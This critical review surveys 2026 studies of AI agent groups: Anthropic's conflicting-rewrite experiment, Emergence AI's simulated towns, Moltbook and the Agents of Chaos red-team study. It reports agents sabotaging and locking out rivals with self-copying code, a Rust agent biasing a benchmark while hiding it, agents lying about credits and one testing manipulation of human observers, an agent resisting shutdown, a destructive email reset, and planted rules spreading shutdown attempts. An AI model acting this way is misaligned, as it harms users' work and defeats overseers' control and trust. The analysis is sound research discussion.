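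*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated consultancies of AI agents wrote business proposals, some for clients whose aims invited illegal methods. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. The final proposals were better for business but ethically worse than a single agent's, and human raters confirmed the ethical gap.

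Shen and colleagues did not find this gap consistently in the two GPT models they tried, and with Opus 4.5 it nearly vanished in two of three settings, including a sepsis task. The later study, which used a different team structure, found large gaps on sepsis in Opus 4.6 and its successors, so the Opus 4.5 result no longer looks like progress. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice as the one a team should match. That is reasonable when a missed case means a death, but extra treatment costs money, and their experiment can't settle how much caution is right.

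### Three agents, three incompatible tasks

The agents described so far did harm without hostility, but those in Anthropic's best-known experiment fought each other. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program on the same machine, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

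All the models soon interpreted the others' work as deliberate obstruction. They shut down one another's programs, locked rivals out of the machine and disguised their own activity, in some cases with malicious code that copied itself. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

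That percentage makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs an agent first won by force, then undid the damage and made peace, and Anthropic counted the result as a truce. The company notes that Mythos-class models often locked out the others before resolving anything, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. For anyone whose work is on that machine, a lockout followed by an apology is much better than an endless fight, but it can still disrupt their work.

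*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a critical commentary, objects that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents the administrator powers that made sabotage possible. Such tasks and powers rarely occur together in ordinary use, so the 98% figure can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents fight or make peace. Seemant Sehgal, who runs a security company, similarly said in TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* that conflict was "a foreseeable outcome" of competing objectives and the means to act on them.

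The objection is right about frequency, and it limits what anyone should conclude from the experiment. But it doesn't account for the hostility, because the agents could have stopped and reported the conflict, as some eventually did. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployment inspired the design, but doesn't describe the case. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes a conflict that nobody assigned. Agents working on mathematics problems were sometimes started by accident in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic had observed this once, in a slightly broken set-up.

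All of these agents were also Claude, and other populations may behave differently. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that simulated towns with the same starting point fared very differently depending on their models.

### When peace costs the users their instructions

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing to write the program in all three languages and keep the version that performed best. The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It also warned itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set.

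There is a good case for calling this progress, because an agent is safer if it can drop an instruction when following it would do too much damage. The three instructions couldn't all be carried out, so at least two users were going to be disappointed anyway, and the alternative was a wrecked machine.

But the agents also decided which user would get their way, and that was not their decision to make. The users had not agreed to a contest or to having speed decide it. One of them may have needed Go because the rest of the company's software used it. Agents in other runs also reached a truce, but they handled the conflict better. They stopped, cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which returned the choice to people.

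An agreement among agents can also make later correction harder. Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop it or change what it does. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be corrigible while the group is not. The contest suggests one way this could happen. If the Go user returns and tells their agent to carry on, it must either break the agreement, which may restart the fight, or disobey its user. A person who wants to change the outcome has to deal with all three agents, and may have authority over only one.

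Training can't simply push agents towards loyalty to their assigned goals or towards compromise. Anderson points out that agents should keep to their goal when a group tries to draw them away from it, but not pursue it so eagerly that they resort to extreme action. More loyalty makes turf wars more likely, while more willingness to compromise makes it easier for a group to talk its members out of their instructions. Agents can avoid both problems by stopping to ask a person, but a society left to run for weeks may have nobody there to answer.

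## What happened when AI agents ran towns for fifteen days?

Anthropic's timed experiments lasted at most twelve hours. In spring 2026, Emergence AI, an American start-up that makes AI for businesses, let its agents run for fifteen days, long enough for them to pass laws, form attachments and hold grudges.

The company designed one small town, called Emergence World, and ran five copies of it with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. The agents' names, roles, tools and starting wealth were the same in every town.

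### How the towns worked

Each town had more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station, and its time and weather matched New York's. Agents could read live news and search the internet. They had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in specific places, so an agent had to walk to the town hall to vote.

Each agent had three kinds of memory. The software automatically recorded what the agent saw, said and did. The agent also wrote a diary and kept a file on its relationships, with labels such as "rival" or "romantic partner".

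Agents lost energy constantly and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, the town's currency. Each agent began with three credits and could get more by begging, stealing, or presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant.

Any agent could propose a law. A proposal passed when 70% of all agents supported it, counting the proposer, and a separate AI administrator then carried it out. Agents could vote to amend the constitution, create a new agent or permanently remove an existing one.

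The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but every agent had a tool for each. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to see whether agents would use them. The prompt called violence criminal, but it also listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to restore Influence, one of four needs that an agent had to keep up. The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some roles encouraged harm more directly. Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", was instructed to create conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to take what it could.

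Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the published logs and found that complaints to the police had no effect and no criminal was ever punished. They also found that crime gained criminals nothing of value and that Influence, despite the prompt, did nothing. An agent that threw a punch broke a rule, but its instructions had suggested that action.

### Five towns, five outcomes

The table shows one run of each town. The crime totals come from the company's blog post, where Akkil and colleagues first described the results, and most of the other figures come from their later paper.

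| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour | Articles added to the constitution | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | about 55% | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 55–85% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | no votes cast | 0 | 0 |

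A town's crime level had little to do with whether its agents survived. Every agent in the Gemini town survived, even though it had by far the most crime. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all its agents died. They made proposals that none of them voted on and neglected the tasks that would have kept them alive.

According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the logs suggest that the deaths in the Grok town were from lack of energy, and agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, suggests instead that the agents killed one another, because it puts Grok's 180 crimes next to its extinction.

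The Gemini town had the densest social network, with agents declaring 43 of the 90 possible one-way relationships. The agents also told one another elaborate stories that matched nothing in the town's records, a behavior Akkil and colleagues call shared hallucination.

Trouble did not always take long to appear. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the researchers' explanation that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but the Grok agents did so within a few hours. On the first evening, Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back, and a little over an hour later Flora, the resource strategist, robbed Anchor. In the Claude town, however, the software that searched for misconduct flagged nothing until the tenth day, so a one-week test would have recorded no misconduct there.

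### Why the Claude town was both peaceful and dishonest

Angelo's headline called Claude the safest model, and on crime it was. But the Claude town also had more confirmed lies than any other.

In nearly all of those lies, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. The lies were poorly hidden, because each agent's prompt showed roughly how rich the other residents were.

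The combination is understandable because an agent had to choose a tool whose description called the act criminal in order to steal, but it could lie about money with the same tool it used for everything else it said. A model can learn to avoid anything labelled a crime without becoming honest, and counting crimes will then make it look better than it is.

It isn't clear that lying was against the rules. Akkil and colleagues list deception as a prohibited act, but they also place it in a category of misconduct that they define as breaking no explicit rule. None of the constitution's five founding articles forbids lying.

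Claude's lead in deception is also smaller than it looks in the table. Its agents ran for fifteen days and the Grok agents for about four, so Claude averaged 1.2 verified deceptions a day and Grok averaged 1. The audit counted a lie told to five agents as five deceptions, and all 29 statements flagged in the Claude town, including some that the audit set aside, came from about six episodes. Lies about credits are also unusually easy to check, whereas half of the 16 statements flagged in the Gemini town were about things that could not be checked against the logs.

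A ledger can show that a statement was false without showing that the speaker meant to deceive. One agent in the Grok town announced that it was dying and asked for one more credit while it held about 15, and it never recharged. This counted as verified deception, but the agent could equally have failed to understand how to save itself.

The Claude agents had passed laws that required public claims to be testable and rewarded experiments. In two of the experiments, agents spread a false claim to see who would believe it. In one, Anvil, the town's engineer, told Spark, its innovation leader, to publish the false claim on a blog or the public billboard. These two experiments produced 11 of the audit's 29 flags. Akkil and colleagues left those 11 out of the total because the agents had declared the experiments in advance, and whether an approved lie counts as a violation depends on the definition.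 Still, a rule meant to protect the truth had given agents a respectable reason to spread falsehoods, which no developer had planned.

### What 98% approval means

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. In their blog post, Akkil and colleagues compared this to a rubber stamp. The prompt had told agents not to vote for everything, so the high share of votes in favour is some evidence that these agents were too agreeable.

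The voting rule explains part of the town's high approval. A proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents supported it, counting the proposer, so it needed six votes from the others. The average proposal received 5.7 votes, which suggests that voting usually ended as soon as the sixth supporter voted. An agent that opposed a law but reached the town hall late may not have had a chance to vote against it. The other towns had the same rule and lower approval, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

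Some of the lawmaking was also less spontaneous than it looked. The agents passed twelve measures within the first day, including Flora's tax on agents that did too little. Flora's role description had called for taxes and an economy that punished inaction. The tax shows that the agents could organise to carry out an instruction, but it is weak evidence that they developed a norm on their own.

### Did well-behaved agents learn bad habits from their neighbours?

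In Emergence World, Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues wrote that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, which they called normative drift. This has become the most widely repeated claim about the experiment, and in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais reported it to a general audience as a sign that an AI's safety may depend on the agents around it.

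The breakdown by model gives a different impression. The rates are the share of all actions that were crimes.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Their crimes | Rate in the mixed town | Rate in the model's own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora, Mira, Anchor | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | Kade, Lovely | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

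Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The two Claude agents committed three in 8,168 actions, and all three were Kade's.

Judging by the logs, Kade's crimes seem to have been retaliation against Flora more than a result of Kade's assigned role, which was to take risks that other agents avoided. Flora had been setting fire to buildings since at least the fourth day, and had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade confronted Flora with a list of these fires, which the software recorded as intimidation, and then stole from Flora twice. Kade committed no other crimes during the run.

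That is retaliation, which looks quite different from learning a norm. An agent that had come to see theft as normal would presumably have stolen from others too, or kept stealing. Kade also had few alternatives, because the police did nothing and passing a law required the support of 70% of the town.

The numbers are too small to show that Kade had changed. All three crimes belonged to one episode in 4,122 actions, and the Kade in the Claude town took only 1,826. If such an episode were equally likely per action in both towns, the chance of seeing none from Kade in the Claude town would be (1 − 1/4,122)^1,826, or about 64%. The evidence for a difference is a little stronger when all the Claude agents are compared. If the other nine in the Claude town were about as active as Kade, the ten took about 18,000 actions in total, and the chance of no such episode falls to about 11%.

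Lovely, the other Claude agent, never committed a crime. On the twelfth day it published a statistical analysis of 2,110 of the town's logged actions. The analysis cited earlier work by Kade and made four predictions, with probabilities, to be scored later. Lovely also built a brick monument to agents that had died. Kade and Lovely did better on honesty than the Claude town. The audit confirmed 12 deceptions in the mixed town, none of them by either agent.

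The largest change in the table was an improvement. Grok agents committed crimes less than a tenth as often in the mixed town as they did among themselves. Akkil and colleagues think that a law-abiding majority restrained them. (Elsewhere in the same paper they describe the majority in this town as a high-violation one, which doesn't fit their own figures, since two agents did nearly all the damage.)

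Neighbours may have restrained the Grok agents in the mixed town, but two other explanations also fit. Much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation, so an agent with calmer neighbours would have fewer attacks to retaliate against. Grok also played different roles in the two towns. Anchor, which was instructed to cause conflict, ran on Grok in the Grok town and on Gemini in the mixed one, and Flora and Mira changed models too. A fair test would compare Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in the mixed town with the same three characters in the Grok town.

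The agents' roles don't fully explain how much crime they committed, however. Kade committed crimes in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok, compared with 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. Anchor had the most aggressive instructions but committed only three crimes in the mixed town, while Flora and Mira, which ran on the same model, committed more than a hundred each.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that how often an agent breaks rules can depend on who else is in the town. Testing that agent alone, or among copies of itself, can therefore overestimate or underestimate its rule-breaking. Akkil and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should test models in the kind of mixed population where they will work. The evidence that good agents absorb bad values from bad neighbours consists of one case, in which an agent robbed the arsonist who had burned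 it out.

### Did the mixed town have 237 crimes or 352?

The breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, but the company's blog post gives 352 for the same town. Neither account explains the difference.

The most obvious explanation for the different totals is that they use different definitions of crime. On the project's public page, Akkil and colleagues count intimidation as a crime, while the definition in their paper covers only punches, thefts and arson. But the paper doesn't apply its definition consistently, because its smaller total of 237 includes an intimidation, one of Kade's three crimes. The paper also excludes failed attempts, which the blog post may have included. Some of the counts are unreliable too. The paper gives Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another, while its breakdown by agent lists only 55 for the entire town.

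An error of this size doesn't affect the contrast between 0 crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town, but it could change the comparison between models in the mixed town. If Grok agents had committed all 115 of the missing crimes, their rate would be about 5.5%, higher than in their own town rather than lower. That is unlikely, because Flora and Mira committed so much of the recorded crime, but it is consistent with the published totals.

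### What happened to Mira

Mira was the mixed town's behaviour analyst and one of its two main criminals. Mira's story received more attention than anything else in the experiment.

The agents Mira and Flora labelled each other romantic partners. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the pair set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower, and that Mira later ended the relationship. Mira then cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Its last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive".

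Sources interpret Mira's self-deletion differently. ThePrint told it as a love story in which a despairing Mira killed itself. Akkil and colleagues called it a milestone in which an agent voluntarily took part in its own termination. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists self-deletion alongside arson and theft as harmful behaviour.

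The voting rule suggests another reading of Mira's removal. Three agents outlived Mira, so at least four were alive at the time, and a 70% majority required at least three votes. At least two agents besides Mira must therefore have supported the removal. Mira had committed 102 crimes, so they may have seen the removal as expelling one of the town's worst offenders, which is what the vote was for.

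The prompt also contributed to the romance by instructing every agent to hug, kiss and flirt, and to show strong feelings through physical action. "Romantic partner" was one of the available labels. Agents had a diary to fill and a special file, called the soul, for their deepest convictions. A language model trained on many novels can produce a doomed love affair from this setup, so the diary entry does not show that anything in the model felt despair.

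For safety, an agent that votes for its own removal is less worrying than one that resists it. Mira's experiments on the people watching the town deserve more attention than the ending did. Mira began posting messages on the billboard to see whether it could manipulate what these people thought. Akkil and colleagues stress that they hadn't programmed this. But Mira's role was to run social experiments on agents' behaviour and learn to predict it well enough to engineer specific outcomes. Mira applied that instruction about the agents in the town to the people outside it.

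### The citizen who never arrived

After most of the agents in the mixed town had died, the survivors proposed creating a new one, called Lux. The AI administrator that handled proposals marked this one as implemented, and the town came to plan as if Lux existed, but no new agent ever appeared.

The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux. They passed a protocol for welcoming it and a law about preserving the town's history, and Kade and Lovely published a letter to the newcomer titled "Your Arrival Changes Everything". The town's collection of tools came to include an auditing tool named after Lux, which agents used three times.

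Akkil and colleagues count a reference to Lux as verified misinformation because no such agent existed. That seems harsh, since the town's official record listed the proposal as having gone through, and an agent could have honestly believed that Lux existed. A mistake by one piece of administrative software became a shared belief and the basis for laws and a tool, without any agent needing to lie.

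Besides the ten residents and the administrator, other hidden language models were at work. One wrote a daily newspaper about the town's events, another decided which blog posts were good enough to publish, and another reviewed any code that agents wrote for new tools. These models took no part in town life, but they influenced what the residents read and what they believed had happened.

### How much can one run show?

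Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its general character stayed the same, though the numbers varied. They published one representative run per town and say their results are not causal claims about the models. The experiment cannot show how much of the Grok town's violence came from Grok and how much from a prompt that recommended intimidation, a cast that included a professional troublemaker and a police force that did nothing. Every town shared that setting, so the differences between towns must come from the models or from chance, but another setting might produce a different ranking.

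The only outside attempt to rebuild the experiment shows how much results can vary by chance. In October 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked Emergence AI for the software that ran the towns, and had received no answer by the time they finished their paper. They built their own version from the published prompts and logs, with ten agents on a newer Grok model, 39 tools, and runs of two or three days. Of three runs without any enforcement, one had 33 crimes and another had none. Five later runs, all with the same rules, had between 2 and 123 crimes each.

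These figures don't transfer directly to the original experiment, which was longer and had a different economy. They also can't confirm that Grok agents are violent by nature, because the team adjusted their town in trial runs until it behaved like the original Grok town, which required making crime profitable. But they make it risky to conclude much from a gap such as 183 versus 352 crimes when each number comes from a single run.

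The rebuilt towns also show how much can depend on one character. In two of the studies, Anchor committed 90% and 86% of all crimes, while the other nine characters rarely broke the law. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were mainly testing ways of enforcing rules, using a protocol that two of them had designed. They do not treat Anchor's crimes as a failure of the model, because the crimes were moves in a game and Anchor's instructions asked for conflict. Yet the same character was nearly harmless when it ran on Gemini in the original mixed town. Separating the model's effect from the role's would require giving each model every role in turn and repeating each arrangement several times.

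Cost is one reason nobody has done so. Running ten agents for fifteen days takes many model calls, and Akkil and colleagues chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models to save money. More capable models might recharge on time and tell fewer pointless lies, or they might lie more skilfully. By June 2026, Akkil and colleagues had announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, and another mixed town. At the end of November, Hyland-Wood and colleagues were still using the first season's logs.

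## What have agents done on open networks, and how much of it was their own?

Emergence World had ten agents in each town, and one company wrote all their instructions. On an open network, thousands of strangers bring their own agents, and nobody knows what instructions they all have. The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. People were responsible for much of this, but the exact share is hard to determine.

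### How Moltbook worked

According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with the help of his own agent. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic forums called submolts. People could read everything, but only agents were supposed to post.

Each agent had a human owner. A typical owner installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, then directed the agent to join the site (Associated Press, 2026). Owners also wrote the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. 10a Labs, a research company whose report on the site is reproduced in *No Agent's Land*, therefore describes the agents as closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors.

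A timer called the heartbeat brought agents back to Moltbook. The site's instruction file set the interval between checks at four hours or more. When an agent woke, it read the feed, decided whether to post or comment, and went idle again. The file also included suggested topics, such as AI life and something the agent had helped its human with that day.

Five days after Schlicht began work, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found its database open to anyone, and it showed about 17,000 human accounts behind those agents. The flaw also let people post under any agent's name. The site went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February with every agent's login cancelled, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

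Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026), and Moltbook's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised October) analysed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook.

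### Plenty of talk, little conversation

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the first nine days, when 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Within three to five days, the agents were discussing governance, economies and religion. The researchers counted these topics by keyword and found almost 100,000 mentions each of governance and the economy.

These counts measure the agents' vocabulary better than their institutions, because a post can mention governance even if no agents are governing. The religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine that treated consciousness as moulting. Its forum had 153 posts, and its 51 subscribers were about 0.2% of the agents.

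The agents also rarely had two-way exchanges. Of the pairs in which one agent had replied to the other, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. About 89% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment, and no thread went deeper than four replies. Nearly half of the submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part barely changed what agents wrote, and that no leaders or shared points of reference lasted.

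De Marzo's team nevertheless found many of the statistical patterns seen in human forums. For example, a few posts attracted most of the attention, and interest faded with time. The two results are compatible because a feed that shows popular posts to more readers can produce such patterns even if no agent remembers any other.

Early Moltbook was therefore a poor example of an AI society in the sense used here. Its posts show what large numbers of agents write on a shared feed, but they are much weaker evidence of what a close-knit group would come to believe after months together.

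### How much of it was harmful?

Three studies give figures from 4% to 29%, mostly because they counted different things.

| Study | Material | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, to 31 January | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.6% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, to 13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts, to 5 February | Posts on any safety-related topic | 28.7% |
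| Zhang and colleagues | Posts and comments, to 5 February | Text matching patterns typical of attacks | about 4% |

The 28.7% includes posts about ethics, consciousness and how to defend against attacks, so it is not a rate of harm. The two figures near 18% are comparable. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort posts into five levels, and the model's labels matched human annotators' labels about 92% of the time on a sample of 381 posts. 10a Labs used similar categories over a longer period.

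Most of that 18% consists of insults and pressure. Only about 1.5% of posts in each study were malicious, such as scams, attempts to steal passwords and instructions to run dangerous commands. The manipulative category is the least reliable, and 10a Labs warns that its classifier may have put too many posts in it. The share of harmful posts also varied widely from hour to hour, and Jiang and colleagues classed two thirds of posts as harmful in one hour on 31 January. They also found that a single agent could flood the site, in one case with more than 4,500 near-identical posts.

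Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts on average, and conclude that the site rewarded attacks. This result looks fragile because four posts received more than half of all the points that went to attacks, even if each of the 15,915 attacks they detected was a separate post. Those four were the highest-scoring posts on the site, with about 2.8 million points in total, and Zhang and colleagues class all of them as manipulation.

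The votes are also suspect. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the dataset, and another post had publicised a flaw that let one agent vote many times. Three of the top four posts came from a group of four accounts that wrote a third of all comments up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. Somebody probably ran these accounts together, so their posts' scores don't show what agents in general liked.

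Open hostility to people was rare. Posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1. A milder contempt was more common and lasted longer. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched more than a million posts, up to April, for sweeping claims about humans. About 40–46% of these claims were negative, often describing people as slow or unreliable. That share stayed roughly level over the period, though it should have risen if agents had been talking one another into a lower opinion of people. The analysis doesn't separate claims that owners asked for from those that agents made unprompted.

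### Telling agents from people by their rhythm

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) makes the most ambitious attempt to separate agents' own posts from those people prompted. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular ones. Li therefore divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts (roughly, how far a typical gap is from the average) by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a score of about 0.1, while gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours give about 1.5. Li treats agents that score below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and leaves the rest undecided.

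The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score, so the method could not score the other 82%. Of the scored agents, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

Li then traced six stories that had made Moltbook famous back to the first agent that posted about each. The table also shows how much less common each topic became after the site restarted, when owners had to reconnect their agents.

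| Story | Rhythm of the first poster | Fall after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Undecided | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | No score | 3.9-fold |
| A secret language | No score | 1.6-fold |

The paper concludes that people drove the first four. It includes hostility, even though the posting rhythm was inconclusive, because hostile posts nearly vanished once owners had to reconnect their agents. It attributes "my human" to Moltbook's own suggested topics and reaches no conclusion about the secret language.

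If this is right, the posts that alarmed people most were largely staged. That would also weaken the argument of *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, which uses the site as evidence that AI societies inevitably lose their safe values.

### What the rhythm can and cannot show

The timing of a post is evidence of when someone or something triggered it, but not of who decided what it would say. An agent that preaches every four hours because its owner wrote that instruction into its personality file would look autonomous. An agent whose owner told it at midnight to "go and look at Moltbook" and left the rest to it would look human-influenced, although it had more say in what it wrote.

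Agents could post irregularly without human involvement, because they were free to wake up and post nothing. If an agent posts with probability p each time it wakes, its score will be about √(1−p), which is 0.5 when it posts three times out of four and 0.87 when it posts once in four. Skipped turns can therefore move an autonomous agent into the undecided group, but they shouldn't push its score above 1.

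The outage could make an autonomous agent look human-influenced. The site was down for about 68 hours, going by the times in the paper (which elsewhere gives 44). Li's formula, as stated, makes no exception for the outage, so an agent that posted exactly every four hours from launch to 10 February, apart from that one gap, would score about 1.6 and count as human-influenced. In a separate analysis of 7–10 February, when the site stayed up, 39.3% of agents looked autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the whole period. The outage may explain only part of the difference, because a short window makes any agent look more regular.

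Posting at regular intervals doesn't prove that an agent is autonomous either. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, although the instruction file set a minimum wait of four hours. Some of these agents may have been simple scripts.

The paper's most quoted finding, that no viral story began with a clearly autonomous agent, is based on the four first posters out of six that had an autonomy score. Only 15.3% of all scored agents were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents 51% of the time.

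The restart is Li's main check on the method, but its results are ambiguous. A person had to reconnect every agent, including the autonomous ones. Talk of "my human" fell more sharply than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism, yet Li attributes that talk to the platform rather than to people, so a fall is not a reliable sign of human prompting. Li also writes in one place that human-run agents came back first and in another that heartbeat-driven agents did.

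Other checks of the method failed. Li reported in the paper's first version, dated 7 February, that promotional content and throwaway owner accounts were associated with irregular posting, which supported the method. The 12 February version used more data and found no significant link between irregular posting and either one. Li acknowledges this, and also that nobody has a set of posts whose true origin is known.

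Even so, there are good reasons beyond posting rhythm to think people were behind much of the drama. The open database let anyone post as any agent, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that researchers confirmed a person had done this to publish one dramatic post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. Activity also peaked during American and European business hours, but this is weaker evidence because OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, and many people switch theirs off at night.

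This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that any famous Moltbook post was an agent's own idea, but it doesn't support a precise figure such as 54.8%.

### Agents of Chaos

One Moltbook post has a well-documented origin because the agent that wrote it was part of an experiment. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, storage, command lines and access to Discord, a group-chat service (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

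A researcher who did not own an agent called Ash asked it to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it offered to reset its whole email account, and the researcher agreed. Ash lost access to its mail, but the secret remained in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work", and another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. A person prompted the post, but the agent chose the words and the moral, so the post doesn't fit well under either "human" or "autonomous".

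Most of the failures in the experiment began with a person, and most involved only one agent.

| What went wrong | What started it | What other agents contributed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent handed over 124 email records | A request from someone who wasn't its owner | Nothing |
| An agent revealed bank and medical details | An indirect request for whole emails | Nothing |
| An agent wiped its own memory files | A person posing as its owner | Nothing |
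| An agent agreed to leave its own server | A researcher who kept rejecting its apologies | Little |
| Answers on political topics broke off | The model provider's service | Nothing |
| Two agents talked for at least nine days | A researcher who told each to answer the other | They kept it going |
| An agent tried to get others to shut down | Rules a researcher had planted in a shared document | The agent passed the document on |

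The last two are the clearest cases of agents making something worse together. In the nine-day conversation, the agents went beyond their instructions and designed a protocol to coordinate with each other. One also set up a background job, with no end date, to check for new messages. The episode used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

The incident with the shared document was more serious. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the text, and added "holidays" on which agents should behave in certain ways. On one of these holidays, Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with a third agent, unprompted, and explained what it meant. The harmful rule came from the researcher, but Ash spread it as an agent might spread a useful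 custom.

Agents also influenced each other for the better. A researcher had asked each of the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira (unrelated to the Mira of Emergence World), to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later gave them a routine reminder to check their email, and both posted summaries of their work. Doug read Mira's summary and warned Mira that the researcher was testing them both in the same way. Mira agreed to stop. Nobody had told them to compare notes. This is a small example of agents forming a norm that made them safer.

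On another occasion, Doug and Mira were right to reject an emailed claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. But they checked the claim by asking that same account, which an impostor would have controlled. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, which made them overconfident.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their cases show what can happen but not how often. The agents resisted several attacks, including every attempt to make an agent broadcast hostile instructions to other agents. They were also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. They seldom used their timers to pursue a goal, and usually asked a person for instructions even when told to act alone. Faulty scheduling software caused some of this, but the agents didn't become more independent after the team updated it.

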